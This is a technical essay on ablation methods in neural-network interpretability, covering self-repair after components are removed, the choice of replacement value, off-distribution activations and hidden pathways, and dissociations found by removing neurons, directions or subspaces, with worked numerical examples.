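Researchers first saw self-repair in GPT-2 Small's circuit for the sentence about Mary and John. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name mover heads, other heads that don't normally copy the right name began to do so. Wang and colleagues called these heads backup name movers.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In the intact model, the right name leads the wrong one by 2.57 logits. Removing all three name movers changes the lead by only 0.28, or about 11%. Removing them together with the eight known backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. The researchers also removed the name movers while holding the heads their method had identified as backups at their original outputs, so that these heads couldn't respond. The lead then fell sharply, which is good evidence that the change in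 those heads protects the behaviour.

Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can be impossible to distinguish from an irrelevant component in the intact model, because the two may have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect. Their method therefore ablates each head twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect of ablation grows.

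This ranking places a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model and 50% for guessing. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage didn't reveal the backups, so the result isn't just a general response to damage.

The comparison with intact-model rankings is somewhat one-sided, though. Wang and colleagues identified the backups by what they did after the name movers were removed, which favors a measure of change after that removal. The method also requires knowing the primary components in advance.

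### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a larger, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer with its output on other prompts, and measured the logit of the token that the intact model had ranked first.

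For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because the removal also deprives later layers of input.

After McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, later layers compensated in two ways. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. For example, when they ablated attention layer 18, layer 20 did more to promote the original answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading token (they call this erasure), also lowered it less after the ablation.

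In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit to the direct effect explained 92% of the variance. But nearly all of the "self-repair" at that layer came from reduced erasure rather than from other attention layers growing in importance.

Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups come from dropout. The Chinchilla model in this experiment had no dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though it might still contribute in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may occasionally break components and so reward robustness.

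### Incomplete repair and rescaling

Factual prompts and sentences about Mary and John cover a narrow range of text, and removing a whole layer is a large intervention. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single attention heads on general text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For their main experiment on Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens from the model's training data. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, then compared the resulting change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct effect on that logit.

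Rushing and Nanda found that many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, even on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. But the repair was incomplete and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens it was larger than the original direct effect, so the model did better without a head that had been promoting the right answer. For some heads with a significant direct effect, that effect hardly predicted the change in the logit after ablation.

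Part of the repair needs no other head or neuron. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, perhaps because the head was pushing in the same direction as other components. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which makes everything that remains larger. For a head in the last layer of a model like Pythia, where nothing else can respond, the change in the logit is:

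Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, instead of −0.5. The 2% change in scale repairs 38% of the direct effect because it applies to the entire logit, not just the head's small part of it.

The overall share of self-repair that comes from normalisation is hard to estimate. Rushing and Nanda give a figure of about 30%, which they describe sometimes as a share of self-repair and sometimes as a share of the head's direct effect. They calculated it as a share of the direct effect, using only the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest and capping each token's value between 0 and 100%. They note that the results are too extreme to interpret without the caps, and they recommend treating the number as a sign that the mechanism exists.

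They also traced some repair to individual neurons in the last MLP layer. The neurons that repaired most had usually been lowering the correct token's logit before the ablation, and lowered it less afterwards. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined. Different neurons did the repair on different text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair.

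Rushing and Nanda also observe that, on general text, the "backup" name movers move names even when nothing has been ablated. This is evidence against treating them as spares that work only after an ablation. They suggest that many heads can perform the task, and that the first to do so leaves a signal that it is done. If that head is ablated, the signal is missing and a later head performs the task. This would explain backups without supposing that training prepared the model for ablation. But they report, from informal observation, that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to be repaired, so the explanation can't apply to every kind of head.

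### Taking over or letting go

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the usual picture of a dormant part switching on is wrong. They had four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

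They turned these neurons' signal down gradually instead of removing it all at once. At a dose of λ = 1, a neuron has its normal activation for the statement. At λ = 0, its activation is halfway between its values for the true and false statements, so it favours neither verdict. At λ = −1, it has the value for the opposite statement. At each dose, they measured how much selected later components contributed to the correct verdict.

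A component that switches on when the signal is lost should stay flat at first and then rise. What they found was close to a straight line:

contribution = baseline + γ × λ

If γ is negative, the component opposes the main neurons even in the intact model, and ablation only removes this opposition. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted contributions at intermediate doses fairly well. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten testable heads in the Mary and John circuit followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

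Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has a single explanation, but their evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. They tested one main task, chose later components whose weights linked them to words for truth and falsity, and found three heads in the known circuit that didn't fit the explanation. They also report that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because removing a head often shrinks the residual stream, while swapping a neuron's activation for its value on a similar statement may not.

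*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) gives evidence of two different processes in Pythia-410M. Researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text, one at a time. As they did, backup heads contributed more, while copy-suppression heads, which reduce the probability of tokens that have already appeared, gradually stopped opposing the answer. When the researchers instead left the retrieval heads in place and blocked only their direct input to selected later heads, the copy-suppression heads still opposed the answer less, but the backup heads didn't contribute more. Copy-suppression heads can therefore respond directly to the missing signal, whereas these backup heads respond to some other change in the fully ablated network.

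If a component adds 5 and another component cancels 2 of that, the first component's net contribution to the behaviour is 3. Ablation measures this correctly, whereas the direct effect of 5 overstates it. But if a backup takes over after the ablation, the result understates what the ablated component was doing in the intact network.

Ablating a component can also have little effect when no other part compensates, because the component's own positive and negative contributions cancel. Liu and colleagues studied a neuron in a small digit classifier that was active on images of 3s but contributed little to the network's score for "3". Its 16,384 paths to that score included strong positive and negative ones that nearly cancelled.

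### Removing features for names

Removing features instead of heads might avoid some of these problems. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a small sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 Small's activations at the last word of sentences like the one about Mary and John. For each of 16 names, the autoencoder had at least one feature that was strongly active when that name was the right answer and only weakly active when it was the wrong one.

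Removing the 15 most name-selective features together lowered the right name's average lead only from 3.71 to 3.33 logits, and the model still chose correctly on 98.4% of the prompts. Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the task but are not necessary, because the network has redundant ways to perform it.

The small average loss is weaker evidence of redundancy than it seems. Removing one feature lowered the lead by about 0.67 logits when its own name was the answer, and had essentially no effect otherwise. The ten most selective features belong to ten different names. If all 16 names are equally common, removing those ten should lower the average lead by about 0.67 × 10/16, or 0.42, which is close to the measured loss of 0.39. Most of the apparent resilience comes from averaging each loss over prompts where the feature didn't matter, just as the bed unit's effect was averaged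 over 365 kinds of place.

Redundancy may still explain why a prompt about Mary keeps about three-quarters of its lead when the most selective "Mary" feature is removed. Other features may also carry the name, since the 15 selective ones accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations. Later heads can also copy the name again from earlier in the sentence, which the ablation left intact. These results come from one small model and a small autoencoder, so the exact numbers may not hold for other models.

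### When only one task has a backup

In a selective loss, ablating a component worsens performance on task A but not on task B. The drop on A shows that A depended on the component, at least with the inputs and replacement value used. The lack of a drop on B is much weaker evidence that B didn't use the component, because B may have used it just as much and had a backup.

The problem with Chater's fruit picker is that the left hand could take over from the injured right one. This kind of compensation can also produce a double dissociation in a network. Suppose tasks A and B both need components X and Y in the intact network, but X has a backup that works only for task B, and Y has one that works only for task A. Ablating X then impairs only task A, and ablating Y impairs only task B, even though both tasks normally use both components.

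| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | succeeds | succeeds |
| X removed | fails | succeeds, using X's backup |
| Y removed | succeeds, using Y's backup | fails |
| X and its backup removed | fails | fails |

In the intact network, both tasks use X and Y in the same way. Yet removing X impairs only task A, and removing Y impairs only task B, because other parts can take over for Y in task A and for X in task B. The crossed pattern therefore doesn't show that X serves only A and Y serves only B.

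A backup could plausibly work for one task and not another. Rushing and Nanda found that repair varied greatly between heads and tokens, and that different neurons carried it out on different text. If induction heads lack backups while name movers have them, ablating a head that contributed equally to copying a repeated phrase and to choosing a name could make it look specialised for copying.

An experimenter who suspects that other components took over when C was removed can use Gong and colleagues' test, which is to remove C, hold the suspected backups at their outputs from the intact model, and measure task B again. If B now fails, its earlier success without C doesn't show that B makes no use of C in the intact model. If B still succeeds, C may be irrelevant to it, or a duplicate of C may have been active all along. Holding outputs fixed leaves a duplicate working normally, so to detect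 one the experimenter has to remove other components along with C.

The number of combinations to test grows quickly. Even GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs, and its name movers have eight known backups. Nobody can check every combination in a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons, so the claim that task B doesn't use C always depends on which substitutes the experimenter removed.

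## How the replacement value and off-distribution activations change the result

Premise 2, that removing a component only subtracts its contribution, is false if the replacement value itself impairs the network's performance. A drop in accuracy looks the same whether it comes from the missing contribution or from the replacement.

### Four replacement values

Let a(x) be a component's activation on input x. Researchers commonly replace it in one of four ways.

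| Method | Replacement value | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing from the component |
| Mean | ā, the average of a(x′) over many inputs x′ | The component's usual level |
| Resample | a(x′) for one other input x′, chosen at random | The component's usual level and range of values |
| Optimal | a*, the constant that minimises the loss | The level that the rest of the network copes with best |

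To define the optimal value, let M(x) be the intact network's output, M(x, a) its output when the component's activation is a, and L a measure of how far apart two outputs are. Then

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over the task's inputs

All four methods remove the information about the current input from the component's activation, because none of the replacement values depends on that input. They differ in what else they change. Zero ablation also removes the component's average activation, which later layers may rely on. Mean ablation keeps that average and removes only the variation around it, but the average may be a value the component never takes. Resample ablation uses only values the component does take, but each one comes from a different input and may conflict with the other components' activations.

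### A neuron that hardly varies

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5.1 on half of all inputs and 4.9 on the other half, and the network adds this activation to its output. The neuron can change the output by only 0.2. The table gives the average squared error after each kind of ablation.

| Method | Replacement value | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 25.01 |
| Mean | 5 | 0.01 |
| Resample | 4.9 or 5.1 | 0.02 |
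| Optimal | 5 | 0.01 |

Zero ablation produces about 2,500 times as much error as mean ablation, although both remove the same information. Nearly all of the extra error comes from the missing 5, which is the same for every input. For any neuron with mean μ and standard deviation σ in this simple network, the error is μ² + σ² for zero ablation, σ² for mean ablation and 2σ² for resample ablation. In real networks, the massive activations described earlier, including those that super weights produce, have a large μ and a small σ.

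But mean ablation can disrupt a network more than zero ablation does. Suppose a tenth of images contain a dog, and a neuron's activation is 10 on those images and 0 on the rest. Its mean activation is 1, a value it never takes on any image. If a later unit labels an image "dog" whenever this activation is above 0.5, mean ablation makes the network label every image "dog", so it is wrong on 90% of them. Zero ablation makes it label no image "dog", so it is wrong on only 10%.

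Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units of their image classifiers at the mean did more damage than fixing them at zero, which shows that no replacement value is safest for every network. I suspect this happened because their networks used ReLUs. A selective unit that follows a ReLU can be at zero for most images, so zero can be a more typical value for it than its mean.

### Missing information and misleading input

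In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways a replacement value can do damage. Deletion removes information that later layers need, and spoofing gives those layers misleading information. Spoofing may make the network treat the input as a different one, or the misleading information may conflict with what other components carry, producing a combination that never occurred in training.

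The French neuron is normally near zero on other text, so zeroing it probably created a false signal that the text wasn't French. Some of the 8% rise in loss may come from that signal.

Only deletion measures what the component contributed, and Li and Janson argue that one can estimate it as follows:

1. Suppose two methods both remove all of the component's information about the input, but one does more damage.
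2. Missing information can't explain the difference, because the same information is missing in both cases.
3. The extra damage must therefore come from spoofing.
4. So the method that does the least damage gives the best estimate of deletion.

Among methods that remove all of this information, optimal ablation always gives the lowest average loss. Let g(a) be the average loss when the component is fixed at the value a. Zero ablation gives g(0), mean ablation gives g(ā), and resample ablation gives an average of g over many values. Optimal ablation uses the value a* that minimizes g, so none of the other methods can give a loss below g(a*). There is no general formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the value by gradient descent.

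They compared the methods on GPT-2 Small by ablating each attention head and MLP layer separately on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They also tried counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on the same sentence with different names. This keeps the replacement consistent with the rest of the sentence, but it leaves some information in place and works only for tasks where suitable sentence pairs exist.

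| Method | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's, for the median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

By Li and Janson's argument, spoofing accounts for about 89% of the damage from zeroing the median component and 67% of the damage from mean ablation. The correlations between methods show that the choice of method also affects which components seem most important. Zero ablation agrees least with counterfactual ablation.

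Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation doesn't remove all spoofing, since every possible constant might be somewhat misleading. The best constant also depends on the task, so tasks A and B will usually have different ones. Using a separate constant for each task is a reasonable way to estimate how much each task depends on the component, but it means no single ablated network shows both results of the dissociation.

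Fitting the constant to the task can also make a component look less useful than it is. If nine in ten test sentences have a singular subject, the best constant for a component that carries the subject's grammatical number may favour singular verbs. The model would then get most sentences right without information about any particular subject's number. Testing as many plural subjects as singular ones would avoid this.

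### When the methods agree

Changing the replacement value can reverse a conclusion. An informal experiment posted on a forum in 2026 tested which attention head drives a feature for repeated words in Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. Setting one head's output to zero cut the feature's activity by 57%, but setting it to its average raised the activity by 7%. Zero ablation alone would have made the head look like the feature's main source. The comparison covers only one layer of one model and didn't include resample ablation.

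Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found much closer agreement between zero and mean ablation in five language models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, including Gemma-2-2B. They were studying whether the parts that matter for one task also matter for others, and they checked their zero ablations by repeating them with average activations in place of zeros. The correlation between the accuracy drops under the two methods was 0.97 for groups of attention heads and MLP layers. For groups of individual neurons, it was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they chose the neurons.

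Losses also remained selective when averages replaced zeros. With zeros, ablating a task's own neurons reduced its accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more, on average, than ablating the neurons chosen for other tasks. With averages, the difference was 36.1 points. The replacement value can still change the size of an effect. In the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, the same difference rose from 19.9 points with zeros to 32.2 with averages.

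These results are compatible with the forum experiment because the measurements are so different. Li and Subramani removed large groups of components and recorded only whether the model's top answer was still right. Removing that many useful components may make the answer wrong whatever the replacement value. The forum experiment removed one head and measured the activity of one feature, which a small disturbance can change.

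Zero and mean ablation can both involve spoofing, so agreement between them doesn't show that either measures only deletion. In Li and Janson's experiment, mean ablation of the median component did about three times as much damage as optimal ablation.

### Normal values in abnormal combinations

A replacement value that is normal for one component can still put the whole network into a state that no normal input would produce. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) illustrates this with a disc.

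Suppose that, for one class of inputs, the activations of two neurons always lie within a disc of radius 1 centred on (3, 3). The points (4, 3) and (3, 4) are both on its edge. If an experimenter combines the first neuron's activation from (4, 3) with the second's from (3, 4), the result is (4, 4), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Each neuron often has an activation of 4, but for these inputs they never both have it at once.

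Resample ablation of a single neuron mixes activations in this way. Grant and colleagues prove that such mixtures can leave the normal region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the neuron axes. In such a box, any activation of one neuron can occur with any activation of another, which is unlikely in a distributed representation because neurons that carry the same feature tend to vary together.

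Grant and colleagues also examined three interventions that researchers use on real models: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping a learned subspace between inputs. All three moved activations away from their normal distribution. They caution that this shift alone doesn't invalidate a result, and they divide the cases into harmless and pernicious ones.

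A change to an activation is harmless if later computations don't depend on it. In the simplest case, an intervention adds v to an activation h, and the next layer multiplies the result by a weight matrix W. If Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, and nothing after that multiplication changes. Later layers might also use only the sign of a neuron's activation. Replacing 3 with 1 would then not change the output, even if 1 never normally occurs alongside the other neurons' activations.

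Whether a change counts as harmless depends on the claim being tested. An abnormal activation might alter computation in the intermediate layers without changing the final answer. That could invalidate a claim about one of those layers, though it wouldn't affect a claim about the answer.

A change is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. This is a neuron, direction or circuit that is inactive on normal inputs of the relevant kind but influences behaviour after the intervention. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which four activations, h₁ to h₄, feed three units:

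- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network adds up the three units and answers "class A" if the total is positive. There are only four normal inputs.

| Input | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
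| B, first case | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second case | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 3 is never active. Suppose an experimenter adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class B case. The activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), unit 3 activates at 0.5, and the network answers "class A". Unit 3, which the network never uses for class A, produced this answer, but the experimenter would probably conclude that the added direction is how the network recognises class A.

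Grant and colleagues' claim that the intervention works only by activating a hidden pathway is true only of the first class B case. In the second, adding the same difference activates unit 1, which real class A inputs also activate.

The example also shows that replacing activations with their average can be misleading. The average activation for class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). If an experimenter replaced all four activations with this average, all three units would be inactive, the total would be 0, and the network would no longer recognise class A.

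### Looking for hidden pathways

In a real model, nobody knows in advance which interventions work through hidden pathways. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore built hidden pathways into four language models with 124 million to about 7 billion parameters. Each added unit was active only if its input exceeded the highest value reached on any test prompt, so the models' answers to those prompts did not change.

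Liu and Chen then ran about 1.4 million interventions meant to change a model's answer, for example from "he" to "she". To find out which successes depended on the hidden pathways, they switched the pathways off and checked whether the new answer disappeared.

Liu and Chen scored methods for detecting successes that depended on a hidden pathway. The score is the probability that a method ranks a random success of this kind above a random genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. One obvious method, measuring how far the altered activation is from the nearest normal one, scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on prompts about gender, which is worse than guessing. The altered activations tended to be closer to normal ones when the success depended on a hidden pathway than when it was genuine. They suggest that a small change can be enough to activate a hidden pathway, whereas changing the answer through the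 model's usual mechanism often takes a larger one.

Their own method looks at what happens afterwards:

1. Record the normal range of each later MLP neuron on prompts where the model gives the same answer.
2. Repeat the intervention, but force every such neuron to stay within its range.
3. Measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears.

This scored from 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was abnormal, scoring between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Moving the later activations towards similar normal ones beforehand raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most of these cases, but it was still only 0.48 for gender in Qwen2.5-7B.

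Liu and Chen also tested the models without any added pathways. For standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on neurons outside their normal ranges. But in a search restricted to unusual directions in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on subject-verb agreement looked suspicious.

The low figure for standard interventions is only partly reassuring, because the check could miss abnormal combinations of individually normal activations even if they were common in ordinary models. In the models with added pathways, the same check caught at most 2.6% of such cases, compared with 80% to 94% of the cases where individual neurons left their ranges.

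The goal of these experiments was to produce a particular new answer, while ablation usually tests whether the model still gives the right one. In an ablation, hidden pathways could cause errors on task A that have nothing to do with the component's contribution, or preserve performance on task B by a route that the intact network never uses.

### Disturbances of the same size

If the damage from ablation comes from disturbing the network, other disturbances of the same size in the same place should do similar damage. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) tested this on a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process parts of an image in sequence while updating a running state.

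Replacing a block's output x with its mean x̄ adds Δ = x̄ − x to the residual stream. For comparison, Kousar and Zia restored the block's output and added the entries of Δ in a shuffled order, which they call a size-matched null. For example, if the output is (6, 2, 1) and the mean is (3, 2, 5), then Δ = (−3, 0, 4), which has length 5. Shuffling might turn it into (4, −3, 0), which also has length 5. Mean ablation then gives (3, 2, 5), while the null gives (10, −1, 1).

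The null disturbs the network at the same place as mean ablation, and by the same length at every position in the image. It doesn't match the direction of mean ablation's disturbance or which entries receive large changes, and it leaves the block's original output in the sum. If mean ablation does more damage than the null, the block's content seems to matter.

In the smallest model, MambaVision-T, removing a single block lowered accuracy on 50,000 images by 0.08 to 1.13 percentage points. The block with the largest drop may not be the most important, because adding shuffled disturbances in the same place lowered accuracy by 1.29 points on average, slightly more than removing the block did. Over all 12 blocks, the average difference between the drops from removal and from shuffled disturbances was only 0.016 points, and the blocks most sensitive to one were generally most sensitive to the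 other.

The null can detect the effect of content in models where content matters more. In two attention-only models, DeiT-Small and Swin-T, ablating some blocks did up to 4.2 and 1.0 points more damage than the null, respectively. These models differ from MambaVision partly because removing a single block from MambaVision does so little damage. Kousar and Zia divided the typical difference between real and shuffled damage by the typical damage itself, and got 0.20 for MambaVision-T, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small.

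Removing a block might do harm by deleting information, while the shuffled disturbance happens to do as much harm by creating an abnormal activation, so equal damage doesn't prove that the causes are the same. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled null lowered accuracy by 10.1 points and real ablation by 1.4, perhaps because shuffling can put large changes where activations are normally small. Kousar and Zia therefore tried a second null for MambaVision-T that keeps the size of each entry in Δ but flips signs at random. The average difference from real ablation was again close to zero, which makes a coincidence less likely.

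Resample ablation did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven of the 12 blocks, and significantly less in none. One would expect this from the example of the neuron with activations near 5. Resampling doubled the average squared error there compared with mean ablation, which makes the disturbance about √2 times as long.

The inputs used to compute the mean also affect the result. When Kousar and Zia gave MambaVision-T larger images, real ablation did 0.23 points more damage than the null with means computed from images of that size, but the difference disappeared when they reused the means from smaller images.

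Removing all six attention blocks, however, lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, while shuffled disturbances in the same six places lowered it by 7.8. Kousar and Zia used the same shuffled order for all blocks at the same stage of the network, so that disturbances that reinforced one another would still do so after shuffling. The blocks' content therefore matters a good deal, but the network can usually work without any one block's content.

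### Sudden inactivation in animals

Neuroscientists have a similar problem. *Acute Off-Target Effects of Neural Circuit Manipulations* (Otchy et al., 2015) compared temporary inactivation of a brain area with its permanent destruction. Rats became much worse at a learned movement when their motor cortex was inactivated, and songbirds became much worse at their courtship song when an area called Nif was inactivated. Yet both skills recover spontaneously after permanent lesions of the same areas.

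In the birds, the researchers traced the problem to HVC, an area that receives signals from Nif and helps control song. Silencing Nif immediately disrupted activity in HVC. After permanent lesions of Nif, HVC activity returned to normal within days, and so did the song. This suggests that HVC could support the song without Nif but couldn't function properly just after losing its usual input. An experimenter who saw only the temporary inactivation could easily conclude that Nif is essential for producing the song.

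Ablation in an artificial network is more like the sudden inactivation, even if the experimenter never restores the component. Later layers can respond differently on each input, but their weights stay fixed, so they can't adjust to the loss over time as HVC did. Retraining would let them adjust, but it might also train them to perform the component's function. In that case, recovery wouldn't show that the original network could have performed the task without the component.

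### How a disturbance can look selective

Off-distribution activations can damage one task and spare another, so a control task does not always reveal the problem. The simplest case is a replacement value that is abnormal for only one of the tasks. Suppose a neuron is always near 5 on the inputs for task A and near 0 on those for task B. Zeroing it greatly disturbs the network on task A and hardly changes anything on task B, even if the neuron contributes nothing specific to A.

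The disturbance can also be equally large on both tasks and damage only one of them. Grant and colleagues call an effect dormant if it appears in some contexts but not others, and they extend their small network to demonstrate this. The extended network chooses the highest of three scores, with ties going to A:

- score for A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3
- score for B = 0.25
- score for C = unit 3 + c − 1

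Here c is a context signal. The intact network answers correctly on the original four inputs both when c = 0 and when c = 1.1.

Their example adds a vector to the activations, but zero ablation can have the same kind of effect. h₃ is 1 on all four original inputs, so it carries no information about the class. Setting h₃ to 0 activates unit 3 on both class A inputs. The table shows the network's outputs after this ablation.

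| Input after zeroing h₃ | c = 0 | c = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A, first case | A | C |
| A, second case | A | C |
| B, first case | B | B |
| B, second case | B | B |

The network can no longer recognise class A in one context but otherwise works perfectly. An experimenter might conclude that h₃ recognises class A in that context. Mean ablation would reveal the mistake, because replacing h₃ with its average of 1 changes nothing.

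Zero ablation can even produce a double dissociation between two components that carry no information. Suppose the results for tasks A and B are

- result for A = ReLU(p + k₁ − 5)
- result for B = ReLU(q + k₂ − 5)

where p and q are the correct answers, between 0 and 1, and k₁ and k₂ are components whose activations are always 5. Zeroing k₁ makes every result for A zero and leaves B unchanged, while zeroing k₂ does the reverse. The network does need each component to have its usual activation, and each one serves only one task. But neither computes anything about the input, and replacing both with their averages has no effect.

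When a component does vary, mean ablation is a less decisive check, because the mean can be abnormal for one task and normal for another. Testing a size-matched null on both tasks could help. If shuffled disturbances also damage A but not B, the selective loss may come from A's sensitivity at that point in the network rather than from what the component carries. Kousar and Zia tested only image classification, so their results don't show how often this happens.

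## Removing a direction or subspace instead of a neuron

An experimenter who thinks neurons are the wrong units can instead remove a direction, a subspace, a sparse autoencoder feature or part of the weights. These units can separate functions that share all their neurons, which helps with premise 4. But the experimenter usually has to search for them, and the search can find a direction whose removal causes the expected deficit for the wrong reason.

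### Deleting a diagonal

Projecting out a direction v, as before, turns an activation h into h − (h·v)v. Suppose two neurons carry function A along (0.71, 0.71) and function B along (0.71, −0.71), like the earlier features for French and cooking. When only A is active, at strength 1, both neurons activate at 0.71. Deleting neuron 1 leaves (0, 0.71), whose dot product with A's direction is 0.5. The table shows how strongly the network can still read each function when only that function is active.

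| Function | Intact | Neuron 1 deleted | Neuron 2 deleted | A's diagonal deleted | B's diagonal deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Deleting either neuron halves both functions, so it gives no dissociation, while deleting one diagonal at a time gives a perfect double dissociation. Deleting a neuron also creates a false signal. After neuron 1 is deleted, an input with only A produces −0.5 on B's readout.

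This works because the diagonals are perpendicular. In superposition some directions must overlap, and projecting out one feature weakens every feature that overlaps with it. With n features in d dimensions, the average share that the other features lose is at least

(n − d) / (d(n − 1))

When three features form a triangle in two neurons, removing one feature's direction takes away 1/4 of the squared length of each of the other two. With 20,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the average loss can be as small as about 0.1%. A loss that small would be hard to detect, so removing a direction can leave most other features almost unchanged even when it can't leave all of them unchanged.

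Some features lose much more than the average, though. A feature at 60 degrees to the deleted direction loses 25% of its strength, and a control task chosen at random will probably not depend on that feature. Removing a larger subspace is also less selective. If an experimenter deletes 50 dimensions out of 1,000, a feature with a random direction loses 5% on average.

### Neurons, rotations and linear maps

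Saha and colleagues studied how much freedom in choosing coordinates is needed before two functions come apart. They multiply a layer's activation h by a matrix Q and divide the result into three blocks, one for function A, one for function B and a residual block for everything else. They allow three families of matrices, each of which includes the one before it:

- Permutations only reorder the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
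- Rotations can mix neurons, and each block is a subspace perpendicular to the other blocks.
- Bounded linear maps can be any invertible matrix whose condition number stays below a limit. The condition number is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any direction, divided by the smallest.

A linear map can separate functions that no rotation can, because its blocks don't have to be perpendicular. Suppose A lies along (1, 0) and B along (0.5, 0.87), 60 degrees away. Projecting out A's direction removes 25% of B's strength. A linear map instead rewrites the activation as a multiple of A's direction plus a multiple of B's, so deleting only A's multiple leaves B unchanged. This works only if the features' directions are linearly independent, so it can't separate more features than there are dimensions.

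Their ablation experiments used small recurrent networks, which process an input over many time steps and carry 256 hidden activations from each step to the next. The procedure was:

1. Record the hidden activations while the network performs tasks A and B.
2. Train Q together with two linear readouts. One has to produce the correct output for A from A's block alone, and the other has to do the same for B.
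3. Every 100 rounds of training, estimate how well the blocks dissociate the tasks, and keep the best version of Q so far.
4. Run the network on 500 new trials per task. At every time step, apply Q, set one block to zero, and convert back with the inverse of Q.

They summarise the four changes in accuracy with a double dissociation index:

index = the smaller of the two intended drops − the larger of the two unintended drops

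If this is negative, they report 0. In one experiment, a network saw noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a cue told it which of the two to report. These were the average accuracies in ten networks, with Q a linear map:

| | Motion task | Colour task |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block removed | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block removed | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual block removed | 72.4% | 72.0% |

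The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is about 31.4 − 3.6 = 27.8 points, or 0.28. This is better than it looks, because the index can hardly exceed 0.37 when each answer has two options and a network that guesses is still right half the time. Rotations gave an index near zero in these networks at every block size Saha and colleagues tried.

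In the last row, removing the residual block lowers both accuracies by about 15 points, so the two tasks also share something that neither of their own blocks contains. The double dissociation therefore shows that each block contains part of what its task depends on, but not all of it.

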